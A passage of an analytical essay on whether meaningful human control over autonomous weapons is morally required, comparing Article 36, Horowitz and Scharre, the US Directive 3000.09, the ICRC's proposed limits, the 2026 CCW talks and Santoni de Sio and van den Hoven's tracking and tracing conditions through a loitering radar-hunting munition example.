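# Is Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Morally Required? The Concept's Origin and Rival Definitions

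## What Article 36 asked for in 2013, and how Horowitz and Scharre analysed it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. "Meaningful human control" means the kind and degree of control over force that many people think humans must keep when they fight with such weapons. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law. States began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and many of them welcomed the phrase as a basis for debate. It is still current. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement of November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned states to act now to preserve such control. The phrase's meaning remains in dispute, and a definition alone cannot settle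 whether anyone has a duty to keep such control.

Machines already select some targets. Navies mount guns such as the Phalanx on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The crew sets the criteria for a threat, switches the system on, watches it and can shut it off. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences.

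Sensor-fuzed munitions are a more doubtful case. Each one releases several small charges over a group of tanks, and each charge has a seeker that homes in on a vehicle. Article 36 groups them with the ship guns, as weapons that strike when sensor readings indicate a valid target. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a person has still chosen the target, because the munition flies so briefly that it is useless unless the user already knows which vehicles are there.

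The user of a loitering munition has no particular target in mind. The weapon flies a search pattern over an area and dives into an object that fits its criteria. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. It was the only loitering munition that Scharre and Horowitz could find in service in early 2015. They compared it with HARM, an American missile used against the same kind of target, which flies for only about four and a half minutes, so someone must have located the radar before launch. The loitering weapon can search for longer and over a larger area, but its sensor need not be more sophisticated.

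Two rules of war apply to all these weapons. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons also worry about a responsibility gap (or accountability gap), which arises when a machine causes a wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

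### A British promise and its weak point

*JDN 2/11*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, describes an aircraft that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports each find to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The note says it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires on its own sensor data without consulting a human. It adds that this would be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system appropriately assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of the law of war.

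They hedged this heavily, saying that both rules call for sophisticated judgement, that the necessary artificial intelligence was probably five to fifteen years away, and that the ministry did not intend to build weapons without human intervention in the chain of command. They also saw a problem with assigning legal responsibility. It falls on the last person to order an activity, but this assumes that the system will behave predictably after the order, and it becomes less predictable as missions and surroundings grow more complex. They therefore expected long missions to have some human supervision throughout, with a two-way data link to make it possible.

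Two years later, on 26 March 2013, the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always—always—be under human control". The exchange, in Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), leaves unclear how much control he was promising. Astor had opened by mentioning naval defensive systems that could run in automatic mode, with personnel setting the parameters. He made the promise in reply to a question about anti-missile and anti-torpedo systems. If those count as weapons under human control, then setting the parameters beforehand is enough for human control.

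Article 36 replied the following month. The group welcomed the promise, set the doctrine note beside it, and called British policy confused. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters at all, so a standard that parameter-setting satisfies would rule out nothing. In its place the group proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements that it presented as a minimum:

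- Information. The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of the reason why any specific object has come up as a target, of the mission's objectives, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
- Action. A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

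An attack that lacks any one of them is outside meaningful human control. Whether an attack passes this test depends mostly on what counts as "adequate", and the group gave no measure for that.

The last two words of the formula, "individual attacks", matter as much as the list. An attack may include several target objects, so the group was not demanding a human decision for every shot. It objected to a machine carrying out several attacks when each one needs its own timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects. Certifying the weapon once would therefore not be enough. Article 36 pointed out that the case for the lawfulness of existing automatic weapons rests on the operator understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it operates. That control changes with every use, so a gun that its crew controls well on the open sea may not be well controlled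 in a crowded harbour.

Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, supplied more of the legal reasoning in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Article 36 published for the CCW meeting of April 2016. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already organises its rules around the attack. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objective, choose the means, weigh the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and cancel the attack in certain cases. Moyes read these duties as falling only on humans, and concluded that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement, however well it might perform.

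Moyes also refused to treat the mission as the unit of assessment, because commanders who assessed a large operation only as a whole could find it permissible on its broad expected results even if many of its individual strikes were unlawful. He feared that autonomy would gradually lead to this, as militaries stretched the word "attack" to cover longer periods and wider areas. National reviews of new weapons would offer little protection, since the broader meaning of "attack" would have loosened the tests that reviewers apply.

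The 2016 paper also turned the three requirements into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability, which now covers the people who produce and maintain the system as well as the commander. Moyes wrote that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, without awareness of what is going on, is not control in any substantive sense. He also wrote that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less control, because people and objects come and go in ways the commander cannot foresee.

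Suppose a group of fighting vehicles stands in a bounded area that the commander knows. A single attack on all of them may be reasonable. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, the commander knows less, and at some point it is no longer reasonable to make a legal assessment of "the attack" as a whole. Moyes conceded that neither existing law nor his own four elements fix that point. He wrote that Article 36 meant the phrase "meaningful human control" to structure a debate, not to conclude it.

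The British government did not adopt the standard. In a written answer of 17 November 2014, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Astor called meaningful human control an "emergent concept". According to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, he also gave an assurance in that answer that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in British operations. That is much more than setting parameters. But the assurance describes a practice, and Article 36 objected that it left room for a different practice later.

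### Horowitz and Scharre's test against weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist, and Paul Scharre led the think tank's work on future warfare. They asked what the phrase "meaningful human control" adds, and what problem remains if commanders can use a weapon in keeping with distinction, proportionality and the rest of the law.

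Horowitz and Scharre found three concerns in advocates' writings. The first is an accountability gap. A weapon that is lawful when it works properly may malfunction and strike the wrong targets, and the person who launched it can truthfully say they never chose those targets. The second is moral responsibility. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, and some advocates hold that humans ought to make it even if a machine could produce lawful results. Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, a short summary of the same work, calls this danger an "off-loading of moral responsibility for killing". The third is loss of control. A faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it, and competition might push militaries to accept that risk.

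Horowitz and Scharre also described two views of the legal status of meaningful human control. On the first, it is only a guide to designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. On the second, which they called maximalist, it is a separate principle on a par with distinction and proportionality, and a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if its use would break no other rule. Some maximalists say the principle was always implicit but did not need to be stated while force required direct human control. Horowitz and Scharre take no side. Article 36 is closer to the maximalists, since in 2013 it acknowledged that existing rules do not explicitly require such control and called for a treaty that would.

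In their primer, Horowitz and Scharre tested proposed definitions against the way people use weapons now. They argued that a definition that outlaws uncontroversial weapons will not win over states and also misses what is new about autonomy. Their example was a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. ICRAC required that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and that there be a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that no one firing a catapult had such awareness, and that no one can stop a rock after throwing it.

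Horowitz and Scharre use two examples to show the limits of the concept. In the first, which they took from earlier writers, a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person has no meaningful control over the weapon. In the second, a fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to launch a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows about the aircraft only through sensors and computers, and a computer will guide the missile. They argue that the pilot still has meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the target and the situation to judge whether this engagement is lawful and appropriate.

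Horowitz and Scharre then drew three components of meaningful human control from a survey of ground, air and naval combat and of supervised missile defences. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained the operators, so that the operators control it effectively. No one involved needs to know everything about the attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who approved it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

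This is sensible as a description, but the method favours the status quo because it starts from the premise that people meaningfully control existing weapons and derives the standard from those weapons. Yet Horowitz and Scharre cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003 and killed their crews, as a real instance of the accountability gap. Patriot belongs to the class of supervised defences that they count among weapons under control. Decades of use without much protest are good evidence that governments tolerate a practice, but weaker evidence that it solves the problems that led people to ask for meaningful control.

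The second component requires only as much information as a lawful decision needs, so a weapon could meet all three components and still fail to meet any demand a maximalist makes beyond the law. Horowitz and Scharre are therefore less neutral between the two legal views than they appear. But they were careful not to derive a duty from their description. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered that April, the think tank CNAS offered the three components as an account of control over present weapons and took no stand on whether the concept is useful or necessary.

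### Must every attack have its own judgement?

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and Moyes's later demand for predictable and reliable technology resembles their third component. Article 36 treats accountability as a separate requirement that someone has to arrange, whereas Horowitz and Scharre thought it follows when people make informed decisions with enough knowledge of what the law requires. They admitted, though, that securing accountability in every scenario needs more work. They also rejected any general requirement that people be able to call a weapon back, while Moyes thought this ability may be needed for a weapon that operates for a long time.

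The main disagreement is over the unit to which control applies. Horowitz and Scharre noted that control might lie with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack on a particular target, or the designers who make lawful use possible. They asked whether each individual attack needs human control, added "Why or why not?", and did not answer. Their example of missile defence suggests that it need not, since the crew exercises control through the rules, the decision to activate the system and live supervision, without pushing a button for each target. Article 36 allows several targets within one attack, so the example contradicts its position only when a single decision covers targets that would each call for separate thought.

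*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were already repeating "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", and that some of them counted sound design and reliable functioning as control. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee later asked the government to embed human control at every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment. That recommendation adds stages at which control is needed but does not specify what a given attack requires.

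### A radar hunter, and two variants

One case shows the difference. A commander launches a loitering munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours. It strikes any vehicle that matches its target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target. Here the profile is that of an air-defence radar truck. No person reviews the match before the strike. In variant A, the same munition searches one empty square kilometre for ten minutes. In variant B, it searches the original area, but a person must approve each target and has only seconds to do so. Neither Article 36 nor Horowitz and Scharre assessed this case, so the verdicts have to come from their criteria.

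The original case fails Article 36's standard. The launch is a positive act, and an army can hold the commander accountable for the result, but the commander lacks the necessary information. At launch the commander knows the profile but not which vehicle will match it, where that vehicle will be, or whether a bus will be standing next to it an hour and a half later. Nobody can explain why a specific object became the target, because none had been identified when the commander decided to launch. Defending the launch as a single attack on "air defences in the area" would stretch the word "attack" in the way Moyes warned against. A recall link would help somewhat, but only if the person operating it learned enough to know when to use it.

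The commander's decision can be conscious, the weapon well tested and the crew well trained, so Horowitz and Scharre's answer depends on whether the commander knows enough to judge the launch lawful. The commander may know enough if the weapon is launched over a desert where recent reconnaissance has found only military vehicles, but almost certainly does not if it is launched over a valley with towns and traffic, because the commander could not estimate the civilian harm to weigh. Their survey of present practice doesn't help answer the question because it includes no loitering munitions.

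Variant A passes on both accounts if modest conditions are met. Article 36 would want the commander to have some reason to expect a radar truck in that square kilometre, so that the attack has a specific objective. Horowitz and Scharre would want the testing and training. Variant A uses the same sensor, software and warhead as the original case and changes only the area, its contents and the time, so on both accounts control depends on more than the weapon itself.

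In variant B a person approves every strike, so Article 36's complaint about the unit no longer applies, but its complaint about information may. An operator who sees a box on a screen with the words "radar truck", and has seconds to respond, is in the position of the person pressing Moyes's "fire" button, and the attack fails Article 36's test. It could pass only if the operator already knew the surroundings, the likely effects and the grounds for the nomination. Horowitz and Scharre would similarly ask whether the operator is more like the person with the light bulb or the fighter pilot. Having only a few seconds does not disqualify the pilot, so it cannot by itself disqualify the operator, whereas ICRAC's standard requires sufficient time for deliberation and would reject the arrangement outright. For both Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre, the operator who approves every strike in variant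 B can have less control than the commander in variant A, who approves none of them individually.

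## Two standards in other words: the US directive and the Red Cross position

The Pentagon set a standard for the human role in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, five months before Article 36 proposed one. It rewrote the directive in January 2023. The ICRC set out a detailed position in May 2021. Neither standard is based on the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive governs how American officials design, test and approve weapons, while the ICRC wants a treaty that limits which autonomous weapons any state may have, and where and for how long it may use them.

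### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not ban any autonomous weapon, even one that targets people. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the CCW's group of experts, explains that officials deliberately chose to permit weapons programmed to make decisions about targets.

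The department relies on testing and training to support the central sentence. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The 2018 paper gives a reason for the time limit. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, even a strike on the authorised target may no longer be what anyone intends. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's.

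The department wants to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or unacceptable collateral damage. It aims to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, not the lowest possible level, while still achieving the mission.

A new autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also check that the weapon's way of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.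 By then the developers must have demonstrated that crews can use the weapon with appropriate judgement and within the law, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

Four classes of weapon skip the senior review, though the central sentence and the ordinary procurement rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
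- supervised autonomous defences, such as the Phalanx guns, that protect people's bases, ships and vehicles from very fast or very numerous attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised autonomous defences that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by firing only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against objects.

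The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the department expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause does not include that restriction, although another section still requires the armed services to have these weapons legally reviewed.

It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to an assessment by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

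### What the department changed in 2023

When the Department of Defense revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), it kept the central sentence but changed "shall" to "will", which an official attributed to the department's style guide. It made larger changes to the surrounding rules.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | The time frame that the commander and operator intended | The time frame, the geographic area and other relevant limits that they intended |
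| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Modified weapons | New tests | New tests, plus new senior approvals if the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved |
| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those that protect crewed bases, or crewed platforms from on board | Also networked defences sited elsewhere, and those that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
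| Semi-autonomous weapons on drones that lose contact | Must not select new targets on their own | No specific rule |

The geographic limit only partly addresses Moyes's worry that control shrinks as the area grows. Because the commander chooses the area, the rule restricts how far a weapon may stray from the commander's intention but does not limit how large an area the commander may choose.

Human Rights Watch objected that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure". The phrase is weaker, though the department kept "ensure" in the 2023 section on testing when stating the purpose of the tests. With the newer wording, the department may simply be acknowledging that no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The newer wording does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

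The group also noticed that the department had deleted the word "control" in several places. An official said at the January briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. But in the passage Human Rights Watch quotes, the deleted phrase was about hijacking, or loss of control to "unauthorized parties", and the department still requires protection against interference by them. The deletion is better evidence that American officials dislike the word than that they have changed the operator's role.

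### Appropriate to what?

Human Rights Watch's main objection is that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgement is, or who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair, because the senior officials decide for any weapon they review, though without a definition to apply.

American officials replied in the 2018 working paper that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. A machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a gunner, so less human involvement may be better in that case.

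They also distinguished judgement from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike might control every aspect of the weapon yet exercise almost no judgement. Automation can also free an operator from basic tasks, leaving more time to understand the situation. The officials' example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly loses control, but the result is what the pilot wanted.

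On this view, control matters only as a means of protecting the commander's intent. The officials compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters compound with artillery fired at the same compound. They argued that no accountability gap arises, because machines are not moral agents and people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they choose.

The point about context is sound, and the law of war contains other flexible standards. But the rule of proportionality at least specifies what a commander must weigh, civilian harm and military advantage, while the word "appropriate" specifies no factors at all. If the commander's intent is supposed to supply them, it matters how detailed that intent has to be. A commander who wants every air-defence radar in a province destroyed could use a weapon that spends a week destroying them, and get exactly what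 they intended without having thought about any individual strike. Moyes feared decisions this broad. The aircraft example does not address his concern, because a pilot wants to avoid the ground everywhere, but a commander who wants radars destroyed may not want to destroy one parked beside a hospital.

The wording matters outside the United States too. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* argues that the American preference for flexible levels of judgement shapes allies' doctrine and rules of engagement.

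In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft of the annual defence bill would write both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include some way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The department would log failures and near misses, and could not use autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

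Most of these provisions concern stopping a weapon or finding out afterwards what it did. They could be demanding for a munition designed to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, because live supervision needs a link. None specifies how much a commander must know before launch, which is central for both Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre. The provisions were still a proposal at the start of December 2026, when Congress was weighing other additions to the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. The Arms Control Association's summer 2026 account treats the 2023 directive as the policy in force.

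### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree limits on autonomous weapons, without specifying whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC came down in favour of law. It recommended two prohibitions. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other would cover those designed or used to apply force against persons. It would restrict the rest through a combination of limits:

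- on the type of target, for example to objects that are military by their nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, partly so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- on the situation, for example to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on the way people and machines work together, so that a human supervises effectively and can step in or switch the weapon off in time.

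The ICRC (2021) acknowledged in the background paper to its position that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable. The proposed ban covers worse cases, where the user cannot anticipate what will trigger the weapon, or where machine learning makes its workings opaque or changes its targeting criteria during use. The ICRC thinks that existing law already forbids such weapons as indiscriminate and that a treaty would make this clear.

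Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if states adopted the ICRC's recommendations, they would debate what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", but the ICRC ties it to questions an investigator could pursue, such as whether the users could foresee what would trigger the weapon and whether they can explain why it struck.

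The ICRC's legal argument for the ban on targeting people is that a person's status depends on conduct and can change in moments. Soldiers surrender or fall wounded, and civilians join the fighting or leave it. The ICRC doubts that anyone can write this into a target profile, and a commander's assumptions at launch may be false by the time of the strike. In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use that target people, apart from anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned by treaty. It also argued on ethical grounds that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies.

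Like Horowitz and Scharre, the ICRC drew on present practice when it proposed its restrictions. Militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, ships and tanks, ran them for short periods, kept them away from civilians and supervised them in real time. But the ICRC thought militaries could drop these limits, and it expected future weapons to operate over wider areas for longer, including in cities. It wants a treaty to keep the limits in place.

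The directive also restricts use, since American commanders must employ a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. But officials set those limits for each weapon and can change them through a new review. Under the ICRC's scheme, a treaty would set the limits, and an approved weapon could be lawful on the high seas but unlawful over a town.

The two sides also disagree about how automation affects control. American officials hold that it has given states more control over force, because sensors and software let people carry out their intentions more accurately. The ICRC replies that the proper comparison is between people who choose the specific targets their weapons strike and people who do not, and that the second group knows less about what it will hit. Both can be right, because a weapon can hit more accurately while its user knows less about what it will hit. But the ICRC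 also holds that autonomy can only make the effects of an attack harder to anticipate and limit. That claim is too strong, because an accurate autonomous weapon in a place that contains only valid targets may well do less unintended harm than a shell.

### The radar hunter under both standards

Under the directive, the munition that hunts radar trucks over 100 square kilometres is autonomous, because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. It is also not a defensive system, so it needs both senior approvals. It could well get them if it stays within the area and time the commander sets and its design accounts for the risk to other vehicles.

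Whether a given launch is acceptable then depends on the commander's care and on the law of war. The 2018 paper suggests that the sensor matters. Few civilian objects could trigger a munition that homes on emissions from a military radar, but many could trigger one that identifies targets by the shape of a truck. With either sensor, the strike could still harm people in a bus parked beside the target.

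A military radar meets the ICRC's limit on targets because it is a military objective by nature and stays one. The ban on targeting people probably does not apply, although the truck has a crew and the ICRC's ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people. The other limits are harder to meet. The ICRC sets no maximum area or duration, but a two-hour search over a valley with towns would break its limits on the situations of use and probably those on scope. Even over an empty desert, someone would have to supervise the munition and be able to stop it in time.

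Variant A, in which the munition operates for ten minutes over one empty square kilometre, satisfies the ICRC, subject to the same condition about supervision. Under the directive, the munition still needs senior approvals because it can also operate autonomously over larger areas. But the commander can justify this launch much more easily.

Variant B, in which an operator has seconds to approve each target, exposes a weakness in both standards, because even a hurried approval is enough to take a weapon out of the category they scrutinise most closely. If the munition can strike only what an operator has approved, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. The central sentence still applies, and by the Americans' own account an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little or no judgement, but the three senior officials who would check a fully autonomous weapon for this do not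 have to review it. The ICRC's proposals may not cover variant B at all. Its background paper distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by whether a person chooses the specific target, and it treats sentry guns that pick out people but need an operator's authorisation to fire as remote-controlled.

### What the treaty talks have settled

States in the CCW agreed early on that humans should have some role. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the experts' meeting that April that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force. Most used the words "human control", a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment", and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". Human Rights Watch saw an emerging consensus on which negotiations could begin. Despite this apparent consensus, the United States, the largest military power, did not accept control as the standard. In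 a working paper submitted four months later, it called the focus on human control misplaced and wrote that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

The ICRC's 2021 plan gave supporters of a treaty something more definite to negotiate over. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 praised the plan's structure as well as its call for new law. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC (2026) again asked for binding prohibitions and restrictions, and in August it published a working paper on the critical elements of a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026).

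The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva that November. Beforehand, seven countries from different regions had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiation in each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

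Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and the conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years (Reuters, 2026). If those rules are voluntary, each government will be able to decide for itself what level of human involvement is enough, much as the Pentagon does now.

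## Tracking and tracing: Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's philosophical account

Article 36 listed what a commander must know and do, and American officials listed what engineers must test. Neither explained why meeting these requirements amounts to control, or why control makes anyone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply this theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argued that policymakers and engineers could not derive laws or designs from the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it meant.

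Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. On this view, responsibility does not require an uncaused act of will, so a person can remain responsible after delegating a decision to a machine. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility depends on "guidance control", which has two parts.

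The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may fail this condition because they see that they ought to go out and help a person in the street but cannot do it. The process must also be the person's own, which it becomes when they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so they cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons but fail this second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

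### The two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, so the "system" includes the operators as well as the sensors and software. Each of the two parts of guidance control becomes a condition that this whole system must meet.

The tracking condition is that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices separate people from the final effects. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a soldier uses a sensor to find out whether there are children at a target. The sensor tracks that fact if two statements are true:

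- If there were children at the target, the sensor would report them.
- If there were no children there, it would not.

A system can give correct reports without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures without error. It did this by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. On their account, a weapon must track people's reasons as well as facts, so that it would behave differently if the relevant people had different moral reasons, but it doesn't need a general capacity for moral understanding.

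The tracing condition concerns people. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge them for those effects, given their role.

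The name "tracing" comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink.

Under these conditions, designers must make it reasonably easy for users to find out what a system will do. Operators must check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Commanders must judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could do all this without better training.

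They present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control but do not claim that the two are jointly sufficient, so meeting both does not prove that a system is under such control. They also say that a system cannot be morally good without it. That is a separate claim about what people ought to do, and the definitions do not prove it.

### How each condition can fail alone

In one of their examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails. Tracking could still hold if the weapon responded properly to every relevant reason in the place where the commanders used it.

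Conversely, a system can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. This can happen when a well-trained commander knows that a munition cannot detect civilians and accepts responsibility for using it. Scouts report an empty road, the commander launches, and a bus pulls up beside the target. The commander wants to spare the bus, but nothing in the system can respond to that reason.

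Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. The same munition hitting the same bus could therefore count as under control if the commander did not care about the passengers, but not if the commander did. This makes sense as an account of guilt, since the callous commander did what they meant to do, but it is inadequate as a standard for protecting civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that control does not protect against evil controllers.

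On this theory, a person who presses the button to fire a weapon may lack meaningful control, as Horowitz and Scharre's light bulb example suggested. The person causes every shot, but lacks control because they would press the button whatever reasons there were against it. The theory also implies that a system with no operator at the moment of attack may be under control, since a person can control an effect that is distant in time and space. Critics such as Peter Asaro had insisted that someone must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rejected that requirement, but they also rejected the suggestion that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough to keep any future weapon under control.

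*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, by Wood (2026), defends the second result but attacks the tracking condition. Wood argues that soldiers can control a weapon they cannot contact after launch by limiting beforehand where it goes and what it strikes. Against tracking, Wood gives the example of a smart thermostat that cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a visiting colleague has a medical condition that cold makes worse. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, yet Wood thinks the owner controls it and has just forgotten a duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that their condition applies to owner and thermostat together. The owner could have changed the setting that morning, and guidance control requires the capacity to respond to reasons, which people sometimes fail to use.

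*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" in military robotics, partly because it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them in order to meet a demand for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory weakens this paradox, since a more autonomous machine may track people's reasons better.

### The radar hunter under the two conditions

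For the munition that spends two hours searching 100 square kilometres for radar trucks, the answer depends on where it is used. Tracking fails over a valley with towns, because the commander's reasons for sparing civilians cannot affect a weapon that reacts only to its target profile. A munition that recognises trucks by their shape may also make the same mistake as the wolf program.

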